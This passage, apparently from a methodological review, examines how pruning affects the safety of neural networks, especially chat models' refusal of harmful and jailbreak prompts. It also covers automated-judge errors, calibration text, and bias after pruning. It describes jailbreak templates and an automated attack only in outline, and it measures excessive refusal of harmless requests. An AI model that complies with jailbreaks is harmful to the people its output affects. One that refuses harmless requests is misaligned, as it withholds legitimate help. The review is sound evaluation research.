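Researchers can't remove the scale confound by rescaling a finished network. In a ReLU classifier without bias terms, multiplying a layer by 1.15 also multiplies the lead and the Lipschitz constant by 1.15, so every image is as easy to attack as before. Scale has to match during training. Where possible, researchers should reset each layer of both networks to the same Frobenius norm after every step, as Barsbey and colleagues did. If that harms training, they can add a dense control network and hold its layers to the pruned network's final norms. If this control is as robust as the pruned network, the gain came from smaller weights, not from pruning.

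They should also report each layer's Frobenius norm and its operator norm in the attack's norm before pruning, immediately after it and after retraining. The first two measurements show what the deletions did, and the third shows whether retraining made the surviving weights grow. Many image networks contain normalization layers that rescale each layer's output, and the calculation has to include this rescaling because the weights alone don't determine the sensitivity.

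To evaluate a training method meant to make networks easier to prune, a study needs to test networks trained with and without the method, both before and after pruning, at each sparsity. If it reports a certified bound, it should also report clean accuracy and accuracy under a strong attack, and state which norm and kind of pruning the bound covers.

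## Pruned language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text, and chatbots run on such models. Robustness can mean that a model's answers stay the same despite typing errors or an unfamiliar kind of text. It can also mean that the model keeps refusing harmful requests, including jailbreak prompts, which wrap the request in a pretext such as a role-play. Studies of refusal disagree about the effect of pruning, much as the image studies do.

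Retraining billions of weights is expensive, so most researchers prune language models and leave them as they are. This removes the retraining confound, but other confounds take its place. One comes from the way the common methods choose weights. Wanda, the method in most of the studies below, gives each weight the score

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_j\|_2,$$

where $X_j$ holds the values that the weight's input takes on a sample of text, called calibration text. It then deletes the lowest-scoring weights leading into each output.

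### More refusals after light pruning

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, pruned three open seven-billion-parameter chat models: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights only from the attention layers, which combine information from different words. These layers hold about a third of LLaMA-2's weights, so removing 20% of them removes about 6% of the model.

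Hasan and colleagues inserted 225 harmful tasks into ten jailbreak templates, which gave 2,250 prompts. Pruning raised LLaMA-2's refusal rate by 8.5% on average across five categories of harm. The gain peaked at 20% sparsity, and at 30% the model did worse than the unpruned version. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral hardly at all. LLaMA-2 was the safest of the three before pruning and the only one trained with human feedback. Hasan and colleagues concluded that pruning helps models that already have enough safety training, though three models are a small sample for that conclusion.

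An answer counted as safe only if the model refused, so a pruned model did not seem safer just because it tried to help and failed. But harmful answers counted equally against the model whether or not they were useful, so the lower safety score at 30% pruning doesn't necessarily mean it gave more dangerous help. At that level, its score on grade-school math had fallen from 19.7% to 15.5%, although its general knowledge score had dropped by only 1.3 points.

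A further test, which placed a published set of harmful requests in the same templates, adds little. The unpruned LLaMA-2 already refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts, which left almost no room for improvement. The pruned versions refused between 5,695 and 5,706, and differences this small could easily be chance. This ceiling effect is the counterpart of the floor effect in image studies.

The other test was an automated attack on ten requests. It succeeded on four with the unpruned model, and on five, four, none and four at sparsities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Hasan and colleagues reported the drop at 30% as significant ($p = 0.03$). Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.09, and testing four sparsities made a false positive more likely.

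### The choice of weights

Hasan and colleagues found that pruning only the attention layers worked better than pruning every layer or only the MLP layers, which process each word separately. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal behavior mainly in the MLP layers and the middle of the network. Pruning only attention may therefore have left most refusal behavior intact, though this is a guess that fits both results.

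Pruning methods designed for safety show how much the choice of method matters. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) aimed its pruning at unsafe behavior and raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) instead protected the parts of the network that support refusal, and its models had refusal rates up to 50% higher than ordinarily pruned models using the same amount of compute. A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model has also started refusing harmless requests.

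Pruning that ignores safety has done worse in broader tests. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) found that such pruning significantly reduced trustworthiness even at 50% sparsity, while rounding the weights to four bits preserved it. *Decomposed Trust* studied a different kind of compression, which replaces weight matrices with low-rank ones, and found that adversarial robustness generally rose while fairness declined, so a single term such as "trustworthiness" can hide changes in opposite directions.

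### Weakness that looks like safety

Suppose an unpruned model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 60, gives usable harmful answers to 35, and tries but fails to answer the other 5. After pruning, it refuses 50, gives usable harmful answers to 20, and fails on 30. A study that counts harmful answers would report that pruning made the model safer, because they fell from 35 to 20. A study that counts refusals would report that pruning made it less safe, because they fell from 60 to 50. The pruned model attempts more harmful requests, but it succeeds at fewer of them because it is less capable in general.

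In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) pruned LLaMA-2 and a chat model built on it with four methods, at sparsities from 10% to 60%, and used automatic classifiers to score the models' text for toxicity and disrespect. The scores improved as the models got worse at language. When they removed the smallest weights, the toxicity score dropped close to zero because the output was, in their words, "not even language".

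von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, compared ability and safety across 17 compressed versions of two models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Eight were pruned. The others used quantization or distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Robustness, meaning stable performance on noisy or unfamiliar input, rose and fell with the ability a model kept. The rank correlations for robustness, truthfulness and ethics were between 0.73 and 0.90. For safety, the correlation was −0.04.

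The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. It is relative to the unpruned model, so a pruned model that scores 100 is as safe as the original, which may itself be unsafe. The table lists the eight pruned versions, all with half their weights removed. Average ability is calculated from the study's scores for knowledge, multilingual skill, reasoning and instruction following. In the 2:4 pattern, which some hardware can run faster, two of every four consecutive weights are zero.

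| Model | Method | Ability kept (%) | Safety kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Wanda, 2:4 | 46.7 | 95.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 52.2 | 99.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Wanda, any weights | 66.2 | 100.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | SparseGPT, any weights | 73.7 | 100.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wanda, 2:4 | 66.9 | 89.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 67.4 | 92.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SparseGPT, any weights | 83.2 | 78.3 |
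| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wanda, any weights | 86.7 | 76.7 |

Among the pruned LLaMA models, the more able ones were also safer, but the two pruned Qwen models that kept the most ability lost the most safety. The Qwen pattern would be expected if weaker models fail to produce harmful answers, but the LLaMA pattern would not. A correlation near zero across both models therefore doesn't mean that ability is unrelated to safety within either of them. It does support von Rad and colleagues' advice to test safety directly instead of inferring it from ability.

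### Errors by the automatic judge

Labeling thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most studies use another model as a judge. Hasan and colleagues trained theirs on 150 hand-labeled answers, and it matched all 59 of their validation labels. Von Rad and colleagues used an existing classifier for harmful answers and checked 100 of its decisions by hand. The classifier matched the human labels 91% of the time overall but only 61.5% of the time on jailbreak prompts, which made up a small part of the sample.

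The classifier marked some refusals with unusual spelling as harmful, and missed some harmful answers that lacked punctuation or were written in a data format. Von Rad and colleagues advised caution about absolute jailbreak rates, but argued that comparisons between models suffer less because the same classifier scores every model.

That holds only if the judge makes the same errors on both models. If the true share of harmful answers is $h$, and the judge catches a share $t$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones, the measured share is

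$$th + f(1-h).$$

With $h = 0.4$, $t = 0.7$ and $f = 0.1$, the measured share is 34%. Suppose pruning leaves $h$ unchanged but makes the text clumsier, so that the judge catches only half of the harmful answers ($t = 0.5$). The measured share falls to 26%, and the pruned model appears eight percentage points safer although it gives harmful answers just as often.

### Calibration text

Wanda's scores depend on the calibration text, which is usually ordinary web text. A weight of 0.8 whose input has a norm of 1 on that text scores 0.8, and a weight of 0.5 whose input has a norm of 2 scores 1.0, so Wanda would delete the larger weight first. If the larger weight's input is much more active on harmful requests, scores computed from web text won't reflect that.

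Von Rad and colleagues measured how much the choice of calibration data can affect ability. They pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT, a related method, calibrating once with web text and once with reasoning problems. Accuracy on grade-school math fell from 76.8% to 36.9% with web text and to 55.0% with reasoning problems. Part of the difference may arise because the reasoning problems included training questions from the same math benchmark. The study didn't test whether calibration data also affects safety, but it plausibly could, because web text contains few examples of a chatbot refusing a request.

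### Bias after pruning

In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three chat models 12,148 questions that lack the information needed to answer them. Each question offers a stereotyped answer, an answer naming another group, and "unknown", which is correct. After the pruning method Wanda removed half of its weights, Mistral-7B gave the stereotyped answer 51.9% of the time, up from 28.2%. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3.5%, so a routine check of language quality would not have revealed the change. Random guessing would produce the stereotyped answer 33% of the time, so a loss of ability that left the model guessing can't explain this result. But the other two models, Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, showed no increase with the same share of weights removed.

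At 70% sparsity, all three models gave stereotyped answers more often, but general damage to the models is a good explanation for this increase. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from the others by leaving out the "unknown" answers.

| Model | "Unknown", dense | "Unknown", 70% sparse | Stereotyped, dense | Stereotyped, 70% sparse | Stereotyped among the rest, dense | Stereotyped among the rest, 70% sparse |
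|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 92.9 | 33.7 | 6.5 | 33.2 | 92 | 50 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.5 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 40.5 | 71 | 55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79.8 | 27.0 | 14.9 | 38.1 | 74 | 52 |

The sparse models stopped answering "unknown", but when they named a group, they chose the stereotyped one only about half the time, less often than the original unpruned models did. Gemma's answers were almost exactly what random guessing would give.

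Rath and Maliakkal also reported that 47% to 59% of previously unbiased questions became biased at this sparsity. They asked each question five times and counted it as biased if any answer was stereotyped. A model guessing at random would be counted as biased on 33% of questions if its five answers always agreed, and on 87% if they were independent. The reported range lies between these two figures, so it isn't good evidence of new stereotypes.

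### Removing layers and training again

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole blocks of layers from four small chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. One lost two of its 16 blocks, and another lost seven of 28. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterward. They also kept at most 7% of their original math scores.

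Their judge checked the start of each answer for any of 27 refusal phrases. Garbled text contains no such phrase, so it counted as a failure to refuse, whereas the classifiers Xu and colleagues used tended to score it as harmless. The same broken output can therefore look unsafe in one study and safe in another. The judge's labels matched human labels on 92% of 240 answers, including answers from pruned models.

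Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the pruned models briefly, which restored much of what they had lost. The effect on refusal depended on whether the training data included safety examples. Their main safety score averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the rate of answering harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything scores 50%. The unpruned Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, for a score of 73%. After pruning and retraining without safety examples, it refused only 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, yet its score was almost unchanged at 72%. Retraining with safety examples also brought back the original model's tendency to refuse harmless requests.

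### Sorting the answers and matching ability

Researchers should give the unpruned model and every pruned version the same harmful requests and report the shares of refusals, usable harmful answers, failed attempts and garbled text, so that failed attempts are not mistaken for refusals. They should also test the same models on harmless requests that sound dangerous, to measure excessive refusal, and on harmless tasks about as difficult as the harmful ones, to measure lost ability. There is good evidence that pruning improved safety only if the pruned model refuses more harmful requests and performs as well as before on both harmless sets.

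People who don't know which model wrote an answer should label a sample from each model, so that studies can compare the judge's error rates on the parent and the pruned versions. Studies should also run each method with at least two calibration texts, none taken from the test and one including harmful requests with refusals.

When pruning does reduce a model's ability, researchers can add a control that loses ability in another way, such as a model with randomly deleted weights. The control should match the pruned model in ability rather than sparsity, because random deletion does far more damage at the same sparsity. Rath and Maliakkal found that it ruined their models' language at 30% sparsity, so the control would need to lose far fewer weights. If the control gives as few harmful answers as the carefully pruned model, lost ability is enough to explain the improvement. If a study retrains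 the pruned model, the unpruned parent should receive the same training, since safety examples alone could change how often a model refuses.
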